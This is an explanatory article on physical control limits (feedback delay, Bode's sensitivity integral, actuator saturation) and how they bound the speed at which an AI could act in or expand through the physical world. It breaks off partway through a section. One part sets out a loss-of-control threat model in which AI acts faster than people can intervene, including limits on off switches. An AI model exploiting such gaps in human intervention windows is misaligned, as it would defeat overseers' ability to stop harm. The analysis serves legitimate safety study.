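# Physical control limits and how quickly an AI could act in the world

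## Why acting takes longer than thinking

Physical control limits are the bounds on how fast a machine can move or process matter without losing accuracy, breaking or going out of control. Control engineering, the field that studies these limits, keeps aircraft level, reactors at the right temperature and robot arms on their paths. The limits have entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because engineers can speed up computation far more easily than motion. A faster chip shortens a calculation, but it doesn't change the weight of a robot arm, the strength of its motors or the stiffness of its joints.

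The *controlled system* is the physical thing being controlled, such as an arm, an aircraft or a reactor. An *actuator* is the part that turns a command into force, motion, heat or flow, such as a motor, heater or valve. A *controller*, now nearly always a computer, issues the commands. Together they form a *feedback loop*, a cycle of measuring, deciding and acting in which the controller uses each new measurement to correct its last action. *Delay*, or latency, is the time between an event and the response to it taking effect.

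### One loop, step by step

Take a robot arm that has to put a part into a hole. It measures, decides, sends a command, moves and settles.

Measuring alone can take tens of milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a robot swing its joints gently while a screen in the camera's view displayed a running time code, so that each picture showed when it was taken. The camera's timestamp was off by 17.7 ms, and another 32.8 ms passed before the picture reached the computer. The robot's report of its joint positions was 26.4 ms old on arrival. The controller's picture of the hole is therefore about 50 ms out of date before it starts deciding what to do.

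To choose actions, the same group used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and a written instruction into motor commands. Each call took 61.6 ms, which they cut to 22.0 ms by having the network build up its answer in two passes instead of ten.

How long sending takes depends largely on software. On a real arm, the message system in *DORA* (2026) carried camera images to the network in about 1.5 ms, compared with 22.0 ms for the widely used ROS 2. A motor command is a much smaller message than an image, but the motor also has to respond to it. On Wu and colleagues' robot, 15.3 ms passed between a command and the resulting motion.

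The arm then takes time to move. ABB's data sheet for a family of its fast assembly robots, *IRB 920T/IRB 920* (2022), gives 0.31 to 0.41 s for a picking cycle (25 mm up, 300 mm across, 25 mm down) with a 1 kg load. The arm is still vibrating when it arrives, and takes another 0.16 to 0.18 s to settle within 0.1 mm of its target.

These figures come from different machines, so they add up to only a rough total of about 0.65 s for one placement, of which the neural network takes roughly a tenth. Even a tenth overstates the network's share, because most robots keep measuring and deciding while they move. Sun, Banh and Niu (2026), in *Embedded Sim-to-Real Visual Servoing*, describe an arm they built to drop a square block through a matching hole. Its learned controller issues new commands about 30 times a second as the arm moves.

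Computing time is also a poor guide to delay. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that, in robots people steer remotely, a filter whose code runs in under a millisecond can delay the motion by more than 200 ms. A smoothing filter blends the newest command with older ones, so its output lags however fast the processor is.

### What faster thinking buys

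In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on parallel computers that applies to any job with several parts. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to one part, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a job takes 10 s of deciding and 50 s of moving, so that *p* is one sixth. Thinking ten times faster cuts the job from 60 s to 51 s, a speed-up of 1.18. Infinitely fast thinking would save only one more second, for a total speed-up of 1.2.

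Some real robots would gain even less from faster planning. In *cuRoboV2-Fast*, Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) timed an arm as it cleared objects from a table and a bin. The average cycle lasted 5.93 s, of which planning took 0.06 s, arm movement 3.75 s, the gripper 1.53 s, and other processing and waiting 0.60 s. Instant planning would make this arm 1% faster. Eliminating the other processing and waiting too would still make it only about 1.1 times as fast as it was originally.

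*vla.cpp* (2026) shows the same effect from the slow end. Its authors had an arm pick up a cup and drop it in a basket, with four computing set-ups whose round-trip delay ranged from 111 ms to 3,653 ms, a 33-fold spread. The number of actions the arm carried out per second varied only from 17.7 to 5.0. The arm worked in batches: it executed *S* = 25 actions at intervals of Δ*t* = 0.05 s, then waited a time *L* for the next batch, which gives a rate of about

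*S* / (*L* + *S*Δ*t*).

With no waiting at all the rate would be 20 per second, so the fastest set-up had already come within about 12% of the ceiling. (The experimenters had chosen that pace. It was not the most the motors could do.)

The same arithmetic applies inside the computer. Sun and colleagues' vision software took 34.55 ms per picture. The neural network took only 11.1 ms of that, and the rest was spent preparing the image and interpreting the network's output. An instant network would have raised the rate from 28.9 to at most 42.7 pictures a second.

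Better planning can also shorten a robot's movements, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for because it treats the 50 s of moving as fixed. Sundaralingam and colleagues' new planner cut the time their arm spent moving by 44.8% and the whole cycle by 34.6%, compared with the previous version on the same model of arm. It did so largely by keeping the joints close to their top speed for more of each move. An AI that controls robots therefore has more to gain from planning better movements than from finishing its planning sooner.

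Slow thinking can also make a control loop stop working, an effect the law leaves out. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, 5 ms of it in the neural network. When the researchers raised the network's share to 60 ms, the robot became jittery and did its tasks much worse. Faster thinking can therefore determine whether a robot works at all, but once the loop is fast enough, more speed helps little.

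### Size and sluggishness

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019) that computing could still become many orders of magnitude faster. Communication cannot speed up nearly as much, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. For many physical systems, response time grows in proportion to size, roughly because a larger part has to move further to make the same relative movement. Physical systems, especially large machines, are therefore slow to respond compared with a fast controller.

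Sandberg measures the wait in processor cycles, the elementary steps a computer could take before a response comes back. The formula as printed divides by the processor's frequency where it should multiply, so its units do not work out. Corrected, the delay in cycles is

*N* = (2/*v* + *K*) *L f*.

Here *L* is the actuator's size in metres, *v* is the signal's speed in metres per second, and *f* is the processor's frequency in cycles per second. The term 2*L*/*v* is the time the signal takes to travel there and back. *K* is the actuator's response time per metre of size, in seconds per metre.

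With *K* = 0.015 s/m, an arm 1 m long takes 15 ms to respond, which is about the delay Wu and colleagues measured between command and motion. If the signal travels through fibre at 2.1 × 10⁸ m/s and the processor runs at 10⁹ cycles per second, the signal's round trip takes about 10 cycles and the arm's response takes 15 million. A processor ten times faster would still wait 15 ms, or 150 million of its cycles. If the actuator shrank to a thousandth of a millimetre and *K* stayed the same, the original processor would wait only 15 cycles, which is why very small machines come up so often in arguments about fast AI.

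The proportionality is a rule of thumb for large differences in scale and does not show up between machines of similar size. For example, ABB's three IRB 920T arms, with reaches of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 m, take 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34 s respectively over the same path.

### Two questions about AI

Slow machines matter partly for economic and strategic reasons. *Physical expansion* is growth in the stock of robots, factories and energy supply under AI direction. The usual measure of its pace is the doubling time, which is how long the stock takes to double. Would the limits on motion slow this growth by much?

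The other reason is safety. When something goes wrong, people have to detect it, decide what to do and carry out the action that stops it. The *intervention window* is the time left to stop a harm after subtracting the time these three steps take. Do the limits on motion leave people any time in that window?

A physical delay can limit output without giving people time to intervene, or give them time without limiting output. An assembly robot needs a third of a second for a move, which limits the output of every factory that uses such robots but is too short for anyone to step in. A ballistic missile's flight time doesn't limit how many missiles a country can build, but it does determine whether anyone has time to talk. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just enough for the two governments to talk by telephone, but only 5 minutes between Islamabad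 and Delhi.

The safety worry is that AI will act faster than people can follow. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace and two co-authors wrote for the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, has four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its future). First, AI may bring very rapid change in technology and society. Second, people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them less control. Third, events could come to move so fast that human involvement is negligible. Fourth, a future that humans do not help to choose is likely to be bad by human standards. The page compares this to stopping a car. The stopping distance includes the distance covered while the driver reacts, so a driver who has no time to react cannot stop in time even with perfect brakes.

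AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive sooner than comparable inventions did, AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, more quickly, and society may change faster as a result. Physical limits affect these kinds of speed unequally. They slow an AI that has to move matter, and they slow the manufacture of a new weapon, though not its design. They barely slow an AI that acts through messages, financial trades or computer code.

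AI Impacts also lists objections. It is unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies do, or whether deliberate steering has much to do with civilisations surviving. Anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity needs strong evidence, and the same reasoning would cast suspicion on many other technologies. The objection that matters most for physical control is that AI will also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. This is fair for detection and decision, which are largely computation. But stopping a danger often requires a physical action, such as closing a valve or braking a heavy machine, which takes time however early the alarm came, so slow actuators limit the defence as well as the threat.

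### Three kinds of limit

How far any of these limits can be relied on depends on what it would take to remove them.

Better knowledge alone can ease some limits. It produced the gain from Sundaralingam and colleagues' planner, and it can also reduce the swinging of a robot arm after it stops. Kotaniemi, Saukkoriipi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Driven Approach to Input Shaping for Vibration Suppression*, measured the natural frequency of a flexible 3D-printed arm. They then split each command into two equal parts and delayed the second by half a vibration period, so that the two swings cancelled. This reduced the vibration by 83% to 97% in three test positions. An AI could spread an improvement like this to a whole fleet of robots in one software update, so limits of this kind are the least reliable for slowing it down.

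Overcoming other limits takes better hardware. The data sheet for one of ABB's six-axis arms gives a top acceleration of 36 m/s² at the tool. An arm that speeds up at that rate for half of a 300 mm move and brakes for the other half needs at least 0.18 s, and halving the time would take four times the acceleration. An AI may well design a stronger motor or a lighter arm, but a factory still has to make it and someone has to install it. Some delays depend on both knowledge and hardware. Kotaniemi and colleagues' method adds half a vibration period to every move, about 0.26 s at the 1.9 Hz they measured in one position, and shortening that delay takes a stiffer or lighter arm.

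The rest come from physics and the mathematics of feedback. No signal can travel faster than light. Sandberg points out that sensing speed is also limited, because a sensor that takes *f* samples a second from a source of intensity *I* collects only *I*/*f* of energy in each sample. At high enough rates, noise from the random arrival of individual photons overwhelms the signal. In practical feedback loops, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies also amplifies them at others. Engineers know this trade-off as Bode's integral, and more computing power does not remove it.

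## Delay: why late corrections limit fast control

Feedback lets a machine made of imperfect parts do precise work. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, writes that it can reduce the effect of disturbances, make a system follow commands and stabilise an unstable system. He also warns that feedback can cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. Delay makes both problems worse because each correction responds to an error from a moment ago.

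Late measurements can make a controller overshoot its target. Suppose a robot arm is 10 mm from its target, and at each step the controller moves it by the full error in its latest measurement. If the measurement is up to date, the error is zero after one step. If each measurement is one step old, the arm reaches its target after one step, but the controller still uses the old 10 mm measurement and moves it past. The error runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 mm and repeats indefinitely. If each measurement is two steps old, the error runs 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40 mm, and the swings keep growing.

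The usual remedy is to make smaller corrections. A controller that removes only a quarter of the measured error at each step still works with the two-step delay, but it takes nine steps to bring the error below 1 mm and keep it there. Delay therefore slows control even when it does not cause a failure.

Engineers usually treat an error as a sum of slow and fast oscillations. For an oscillation of frequency *ω*, measured in radians per second (rad/s), a delay of *τ* seconds makes the correction lag the error by an angle of *ωτ* radians. One cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s. At that frequency, a delay of 50 ms, about the age of the camera pictures in Wu and colleagues' robot, causes a lag of 18 degrees, which hardly matters. At ten cycles per second the lag is 180 degrees, so the correction pushes in the same direction as the error. If that push is as large as the error, the oscillation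 sustains itself.

The *phase margin* is the extra shift a loop can take before this happens. Engineers measure it at the crossover frequency, where the loop's response is as large as the error. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a delay reduces the phase margin by the crossover frequency times the delay. In their example, adding a delay puts an upper limit on the gain (the strength of the corrections) of a loop that previously had none, and the crossover frequency has to stay below 2.03 rad/s.

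*Adaptive Control* (2024) defines the *delay margin* as the additional delay that will make the loop unstable. It equals the phase margin, in radians, divided by the crossover frequency. With a phase margin of 60 degrees, a loop with a crossover at 10 rad/s has a delay margin of 105 ms, and a loop ten times as fast has a delay margin of only 10.5 ms.

### Bode's integral

A gentle, slow loop leaves fast disturbances uncorrected. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a law that shows what a more aggressive loop costs. It concerns the *sensitivity* *S*, the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback cuts the effect to a tenth, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. The value differs from one frequency to another. For a system that is stable when left alone,

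∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas cancel exactly. For a system that runs away when left alone,

∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = π Σ Re(*p*ᵢ).

Here the *p*ᵢ are the system's unstable poles, numbers that describe its runaway motions. The real part Re(*p*ᵢ) is the rate at which each motion grows. If the system has only one runaway motion and it doesn't oscillate, the right-hand side is π*p*, where *p* is the *divergence rate* (unrelated to the *p* in Amdahl's law). An error in such a system grows as e^(*pt*) and doubles every 0.69/*p* seconds. The harm that feedback does at some frequencies in an unstable system always outweighs the good it does at others.

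Gunter Stein (2003), in the printed version of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt". A control engineer is like a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Modern design software is a more powerful digging machine, but the amount of dirt stays the same. An unstable system has more dirt to move.

For example, cutting disturbances tenfold between 0 and 1 rad/s creates an area of ln 10, or about 2.3, that amplification at other frequencies must offset. If the engineer spreads this area evenly over the next 10 rad/s, feedback amplifies disturbances there by 26%. Spreading it over only 2 rad/s more than triples them.

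A feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. In theory an engineer could spread the amplification over such a wide range of frequencies that it would be too small to matter at any of them. Stein points out that the hardware would have to respond exactly as designed over that whole range. Real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, which he calls the loop's *available bandwidth*. Above it, metal flexes, fluid compresses and computers sample too slowly. The suppression and the amplification both have to take place below that frequency.

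Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, agree that such thin spreading is rarely practical. They also explain that the law holds only if the loop's response at high frequencies falls off faster than in inverse proportion to frequency. In their example of a loop that falls off too slowly to meet this condition, the integral is −π/2, a net gain. This exception is of little use in practice, because motors, sensors and structures each add a lag, which makes a physical loop's response fall off faster.

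Delay doesn't increase the total disturbance amplification that a feedback loop must accept in exchange for suppressing disturbances at other frequencies, but it narrows the range of frequencies over which the loop can spread that amplification. At an angular frequency of 1/*τ*, a delay of *τ* makes the correction lag by 57 degrees, which is more than the whole phase margin of many loops.

### Balancing a stick

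A stick balanced on a palm is the standard example of an unstable system. If all its weight is at the top, its divergence rate *p* is √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* is the stick's length, so a short stick falls faster than a long one. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. If the person keeps the sensitivity constant over that range, Bode's integral gives a minimum sensitivity of exp(π*p*/12.6), which is 2.2 for a 1 m stick and 4.8 for a 0.25 m stick.

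Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, include delay directly. Their model is a cart of mass *M*, which stands for the arm, carrying a mass *m* at a height *l* on a weightless rod. (The height *l* is an effective length, equal to two thirds of the length of a real, uniform stick.) The divergence rate is

*p* = √((*M* + *m*)*g* / (*Ml*)).

They prove that, at the worst frequency, the loop amplifies measurement noise by at least e^(*τp*), where *τ* is the total delay from measurement to action and *p* is the growth rate. Let *T* be the factor by which the loop passes measurement noise on to the position of the stick. *T* depends on frequency, but it also has a value at *p*, and any controller that keeps the stick up must make that value exactly 1. The delay contributes a factor to *T* that equals e^(−*τp*) at *p*, so the rest of *T* must equal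 e^(*τp*) there. By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, the rest of *T* must be at least that large at some ordinary frequency of oscillation. At ordinary frequencies a delay changes the timing of a signal but not its size, so *T* as a whole is at least e^(*τp*) there too.

The result makes physical sense because any error in the stick's position grows by a factor of e^(*τp*) during the delay, so a small measurement error is larger by the time the correction arrives.

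Leong and Doyle use *M* = 3.25 kg, *m* = 0.1 kg and a delay of 0.3 s, which is typical of people who balance by sight. With *l* = 1 m, *p* is 3.2 per second and the loop amplifies noise by a factor of at least 2.6. With *l* = 0.25 m, *p* doubles to 6.4 per second and the minimum rises to 6.7. Cutting the delay to 0.03 s, which is realistic for a machine, lowers that minimum to 1.2. The weight of the stick hardly matters. They say a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is more tiring to hold.

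Looking at a point below *l* multiplies the bound by a further factor. For someone who looks halfway up the 1 m stick, the formula gives a minimum of about 16, far worse than for the short stick, so a badly placed sensor can do more harm than a long delay.

Leong and Doyle also suggest an experiment that separates delay from muscle power. A hand that shakes in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks sharper when the head shakes at the same rate. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but following a moving hand depends on vision, which is slow, while a much faster reflex from the inner ear compensates for head movements.

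The bound applies only to measurement noise, and its importance depends on the sensor. Amplifying an error of 0.1 mm by a factor of 6.7 is harmless in most tasks. But delay can also make balancing impossible. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that if a system has one non-oscillating runaway motion, no fixed linear controller can stabilize it at every delay from zero up to more than 2/*p*. For the 0.25 m stick, this limit is 0.31 s, barely more than the human delay. Systems that diverge slowly can tolerate much longer delays. The limit is about 18 s for one of the paper's examples, which has *p* = 0.108 per second.

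### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Grumman built two, and Honeywell, where Stein worked, supplied the control hardware and software.

An aircraft is unstable in pitch when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If the nose rises a little, the lift grows and pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes accept this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, which made the X-29 highly unstable at subsonic speeds. Its divergence rate reached 6 rad/s, so an error in pitch doubled every 0.12 s. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot (0.3 m) long.

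He then went through the hardware in the loop to find the available bandwidth.

| Part of the loop | Predictable up to about | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 120 rad/s or more | The sensors' own response |
| Airflow | 100 rad/s | Air has mass and takes time to adjust to a moving surface |
| Hydraulic actuators | 70 rad/s | Valves, compressible fluid and flexing mounts |
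| Airframe | 40 rad/s | The fuselage starts to bend |
| Flight computers | 30–40 rad/s | They sample 80 times a second |

Stein settled on 40 rad/s. (For large commands the usable range is narrower still because actuators can move only so fast, a problem that contributed to the crash of a Swedish Gripen prototype in 1989.)

The best possible controller follows from these numbers without any design work. Stein assumed a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to *Ω*₁ = 3 rad/s, stays flat at its peak up to the available bandwidth *Ω*ₐ, and then returns to 1. Bode's integral fixes the height of the peak. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes it as

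peak = exp((π*p* + *Ω*₁) / *Ω*ₐ).

With the X-29's values, this comes to 1.73, and Stein gives about 1.75. The largest phase margin he could get from a realisable loop of this shape was 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45.

Several teams had already used automated design tools to look for a controller that met the specification, but none found one, and the X-29 flew only because it received a special exemption. Measurements in flight came very close to Stein's calculated loop. His rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the divergence rate, but the X-29's was less than seven times. With a bandwidth of ten times the divergence rate, or 60 rad/s, the formula gives a peak of 1.44.

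The aircraft could also tolerate little delay. One of the NASA models that Grauer examined, for flight at nine tenths of the speed of sound, has a phase margin of 35 degrees and a crossover at 14.3 rad/s, which gives a delay margin of 43 ms. A single call to Wu and colleagues' neural network took longer than that before they sped it up.

Switching off the X-29's controller would not have made it safe. Stein says that when the controller fails in an unstable aircraft like this, "you eject or you die", and the X-29 carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups to guard against such a failure. An off switch dependably stops a stable machine, but an unstable one needs a working controller until it has come to rest.

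### NASA's second look, and the X-59

Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, repeated Stein's calculation with detailed models of the X-29. The results confirmed the value of 40 rad/s but contradicted Stein's explanation of it. The limit came mainly from the actuators, which started to lag at about 20 rad/s, and the control law (the rule that turns measurements into commands). The fuselage did not start to bend until about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough.

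In one model, Grauer added the parts of the loop in stages. With only the actuators, airframe and basic controller, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Adding the pitch sensor and the filters that block structural vibration reduced it to 16 rad/s. A lead filter, which anticipates a signal by responding to how fast it is changing, then raised it to 40 rad/s. The integral of the log sensitivity over frequency was 9.5872 in all three cases, which is π times the model's divergence rate of 3.0517. The lead filter therefore redistributed sensitivity across frequencies without reducing this total.

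Clever design more than doubled the available bandwidth with the same actuators, which weakens Stein's claim that hardware alone sets it. An AI might find similar gains in other machines, but there is less to gain when other hardware limits are close, as Grauer found with the X-59.

The X-59 is a NASA research aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026), and was still in flight testing in October. It uses the same actuator as the X-29 for its main pitch control. At worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a divergence rate of 3.1 rad/s, but its structure also starts to flex at about half the frequency, 33 rad/s. This lower frequency ruled out the simple lead filter that had worked on the X-29.

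Grauer calculated the X-59's sensitivity peak at 203 flight conditions. Stein's formula, using an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s estimated from the hardware, predicted a more robust aircraft than the detailed models did. The engineers had replaced the generic military requirements with lower ones suited to the X-59's mission, and a direct check found the aircraft's margins adequate. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The imprecision comes from the estimate of available bandwidth, since Bode's integral held in every case Grauer checked. Stein's rule of ten is just as rough, because the X-59 passes it when judged by the frequency at which its structure flexes, yet its designers still struggled.

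### Distance

Ringh and colleagues list three sources of delay: communication, computation and physical transport. Communication takes time however fast the computers are, because signals travel at about 210,000 km per second in fibre and 300,000 km per second by radio. The table shows Leong and Doyle's bound for their two sticks with the controller at various distances, assuming the signal's round trip is the only delay.

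| Distance to the controller | Round trip | Noise amplification, 1 m stick | Noise amplification, 0.25 m stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km (fibre) | 1 ms | at least 1.003 | at least 1.006 |
| 1,000 km (fibre) | 9.5 ms | at least 1.03 | at least 1.06 |
| 10,000 km (fibre) | 95 ms | at least 1.35 | at least 1.8 |
| Earth to Moon (radio) | 2.6 s | at least 3,500 | at least 12 million |

Signal delay within a country hardly matters for systems like these. Between continents it is noticeable, and a controller on the Moon could not balance a stick on Earth. The radio delay to and from a controller 6,400 km away would have used up the X-29's 43 ms margin, even if the controller computed instantly.

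A cheap remedy for delay is to run the fast loop on a small computer on the machine, while a distant computer sends it goals or plans a few times a second or less. Distance therefore limits how much of the control an AI can centralise, but has little effect on how fast its machines can work. It does matter when a person takes over a machine remotely, because the signal's travel time adds to the person's own delay of about 0.3 s.

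### What better thinking can change

A good model of the controlled system can make up for part of a delay. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that runs a simulation of the system alongside the real one. The simulation includes the effect of commands that have been sent but have not yet acted, so the controller can respond to where the system should soon be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a controller without any delay, then combines it with Smith's predictor, and notes that the method still depends heavily on an accurate model.

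The delay may also be unknown. The method in *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (2025) estimates the delay during operation, within known bounds, and uses a neural network to approximate the prediction. It works only for systems whose state cannot become infinite before the first command takes effect.

Leong and Doyle's bound already covers linear controllers that predict, so prediction does not avoid it. A prediction starts from a measurement, and in an unstable system any measurement error grows with time. For the 0.25 m stick and a delay of 0.3 s, an initial error of 1 mm becomes 6.7 mm by the time the command acts, even if the model is perfect.

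Both Leong and Doyle's proof and the limit of 2/*p* assume a linear controller, but a neural network is not linear. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) proves a related limit for a linear system under any controller that stabilises it using only past and present measurements, including controllers that learn. The limit applies to the total push on the system, meaning the command plus the disturbance. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the typical size of this push is at least the unpredictable part of the disturbance multiplied by the factor by which each runaway motion grows in one time step. Making the controller more intelligent reduces neither number. A sensor that detects a gust before it arrives can help, because the theorem assumes that the controller has no such warning.

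Planning offers a bigger gain. A controller can use a model to work out a whole movement in advance, then send the commands without waiting for measurements. Engineers call this *feedforward*. Because the commands do not depend on late measurements, delay cannot make them unstable, and the machine can move as fast as its motors and structure allow. The planner of Sundaralingam and colleagues and the vibration-cancelling commands of Kotaniemi and colleagues both use feedforward. Feedback then only has to correct the model's errors. If the model is off by 1%, a 300 mm move misses by 3 mm, which a slow feedback loop can correct.

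Without feedback, even an excellent motion plan quickly fails to stabilize an unstable system, because small errors grow. At the divergence rate of the 0.25 m stick, an error of 0.1 mm grows to 100 mm in about 1.1 s.

Changing the machine itself is often the most effective option. A longer stick, a lower centre of gravity or a wider base reduces *p* or removes the instability. This usually has drawbacks. The tail that makes an aircraft stable, for example, adds weight and drag. Stein reports that the Airbus A320 is designed to be stable even though it relies on electronic controls, and that designers at Boeing expected to build unstable airliners only if they were supersonic.

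### Stable tasks

Many useful machines are stable on their own. A conveyor belt stops when its motor stops, a robot arm with its brakes on stays where it is, and most furnaces cool down when the heat is off. For such systems *p* is zero and Leong and Doyle's bound falls to 1, which is no restriction. Ringh and colleagues point out that a stable system can tolerate any delay, since it stays stable even if the controller does nothing. An AI that wanted to expand production quickly could use stable machines for most of the work, and the limits caused by instability would then barely slow it down.

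Delay still limits how fast a stable machine can react to surprises. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) calculates the speed above which a drone can no longer avoid an obstacle. It depends on how far the drone can see, how long it takes to capture and process a picture, and how long it needs to tilt and move aside. In simplified form,

top speed = sensing range / (processing delay + time to dodge).

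With a sensing range of 10 m, a delay of 0.1 s and a dodge of 0.5 s, the drone's top speed is 16.7 m/s. Removing the delay would raise it to only 20 m/s, while doubling the sensing range would raise it to 33 m/s. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends the analysis to moving obstacles, where the limit applies to the speed at which the drone and obstacle approach each other. If the obstacle comes straight at the drone at 10 m/s, the drone's top speed drops from 16.7 to 6.7 m/s.

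## Saturation: the limits of force, speed and power

Even with no processing delay, the drone in the last example would need half a second to move aside, because its motors have limited thrust. An actuator is in *saturation* when it is already producing its maximum force, speed or power. A larger command then has no effect, however good the controller is.

### The shortest possible move

Suppose a machine has to carry a load over a distance *d*, starting and finishing at rest, and can speed it up or slow it down by at most *a*. After *t* seconds the load can be moving no faster than *at*. If the whole move takes *T* seconds, its speed must also stay below *a*(*T* − *t*), or it could not stop in time. On a graph of speed against time these two limits form a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*/2. The distance covered is the area under the speed curve, so it can be at most *aT*²/4. The shortest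 time is therefore

*T* = 2√(*d*/*a*),

and the only way to achieve it is to accelerate fully for half the time and then brake fully for the other half.

At 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity, a 1 m move takes 0.63 s and the load reaches 3.2 m/s at the midpoint. At 40 m/s², the move takes 0.32 s and the top speed is 6.3 m/s. Halving the time takes four times the force. Power is force times speed, and the top speed doubles, so the peak power is eight times as high. For a 10 kg load, the force rises from 100 to 400 N and the peak power from about 320 to 2,500 W. The kinetic energy at the midpoint rises from 50 to 200 J, and the brakes turn it into heat unless the machine can recover it.

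If the motor travels with the load, it must also accelerate its own mass, which reduces the acceleration it can achieve. At 50 N of force per kilogram of motor, a 2.5 kg motor can accelerate itself and the 10 kg load at 10 m/s². Reaching 40 m/s² takes a 40 kg motor, which uses four fifths of its force to move itself. No motor of this type could reach 50 m/s², whatever its size. Designers avoid part of the problem by mounting heavy motors on a fixed base, though the motors still have to move the arm.

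Many machines also have a top speed *v*. If the move is long enough for the machine to reach it, the shortest time becomes *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the 1 m move takes 0.70 s at 10 m/s² and 0.55 s at 40 m/s², so four times the force saves only 0.15 s. A stronger motor cuts the time of a short move by a larger percentage than that of a long one.

### Grip, slosh and vibration

The load often sets a lower limit on acceleration than the motor does. Friction can accelerate a box on a tray at no more than *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. If *μ* is 0.5, the box slides when the tray accelerates faster than 4.9 m/s², so moving it 1 m from rest to rest takes at least 0.90 s, however powerful the motor is. A gripper can hold an object more firmly by squeezing harder, but a fragile object such as an egg limits how hard it can squeeze.

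Sloshing liquids impose another limit. Under a steady acceleration of 10 m/s², the surface of a liquid tilts by about 45 degrees, and at 40 m/s² by 76 degrees. When the container stops, the liquid keeps sloshing and pushes on the walls. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), published by a NATO advisory group on aerospace research, describes this problem in a training aircraft and two tankers. Their fuel sloshed at about the same frequency as the aircraft's natural swaying, so when pilots tried to stop the swaying with the rudder, the fuel made it worse. New baffles in the tanks solved the problem.

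Structures also bend. If a motor accelerates a load through a springy arm whose natural frequency is *ω* (in rad/s), the load lags behind by *a*/*ω*². For an arm that vibrates five times a second, the lag is 10 mm at 10 m/s² and 41 mm at 40 m/s². If the braking then ends suddenly, the load swings by about that much on either side of its target. If each full swing is 27% smaller than the one before, the vibration takes 2.9 s to fall below 0.1 mm at the lower acceleration and 3.8 s at the higher. Quadrupling the force therefore shortens the travel by 0.3 s but lengthens the wait for the arm to settle by 0.9 s. ABB's assembly arms settle in less than 0.2 s, so they must be far stiffer or better damped than the arm in this example.

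Vibration can also enter a pilot's commands. In early flights of the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the wings flexed 4.3 times a second at high speed. AGARD reports that this shook the pilot's arm, which moved the thrust lever and the stick and so kept the wings flexing. The pilots were doing this involuntarily, since they cannot deliberately move a control much faster than three times a second. Engineers solved the problem by filtering out commands at the frequency of the wings' flexing.

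*Input shaping*, the vibration-cancelling method that Kotaniemi and colleagues used, can remove much of the wait for an arm to settle. For the arm in the example, splitting each command into two halves adds only 0.1 s to a move. But the controller must be tuned to the arm's frequency, which changes with the load and the arm's reach. If the tuning is off by 10%, about 16% of the swing remains. Splitting the command into a quarter, a half and a quarter reduces this to about 2%, but adds another 0.1 s. Shaping gives the motor no extra force, so a shaped move always takes longer than 2√(*d*/*a*).

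### The point of no return

A weak actuator makes a stable machine slow, but it can lose control of an unstable one. Stein points out that feedback can hold an unstable system only within a limited region, because every actuator has a maximum output.

Let *x* be the error in a system with divergence rate *p*. Left alone, the error grows at a rate of *px*. If the actuator can reduce it at a rate of at most *U*, the net rate of growth is at least

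*px* − *U*.

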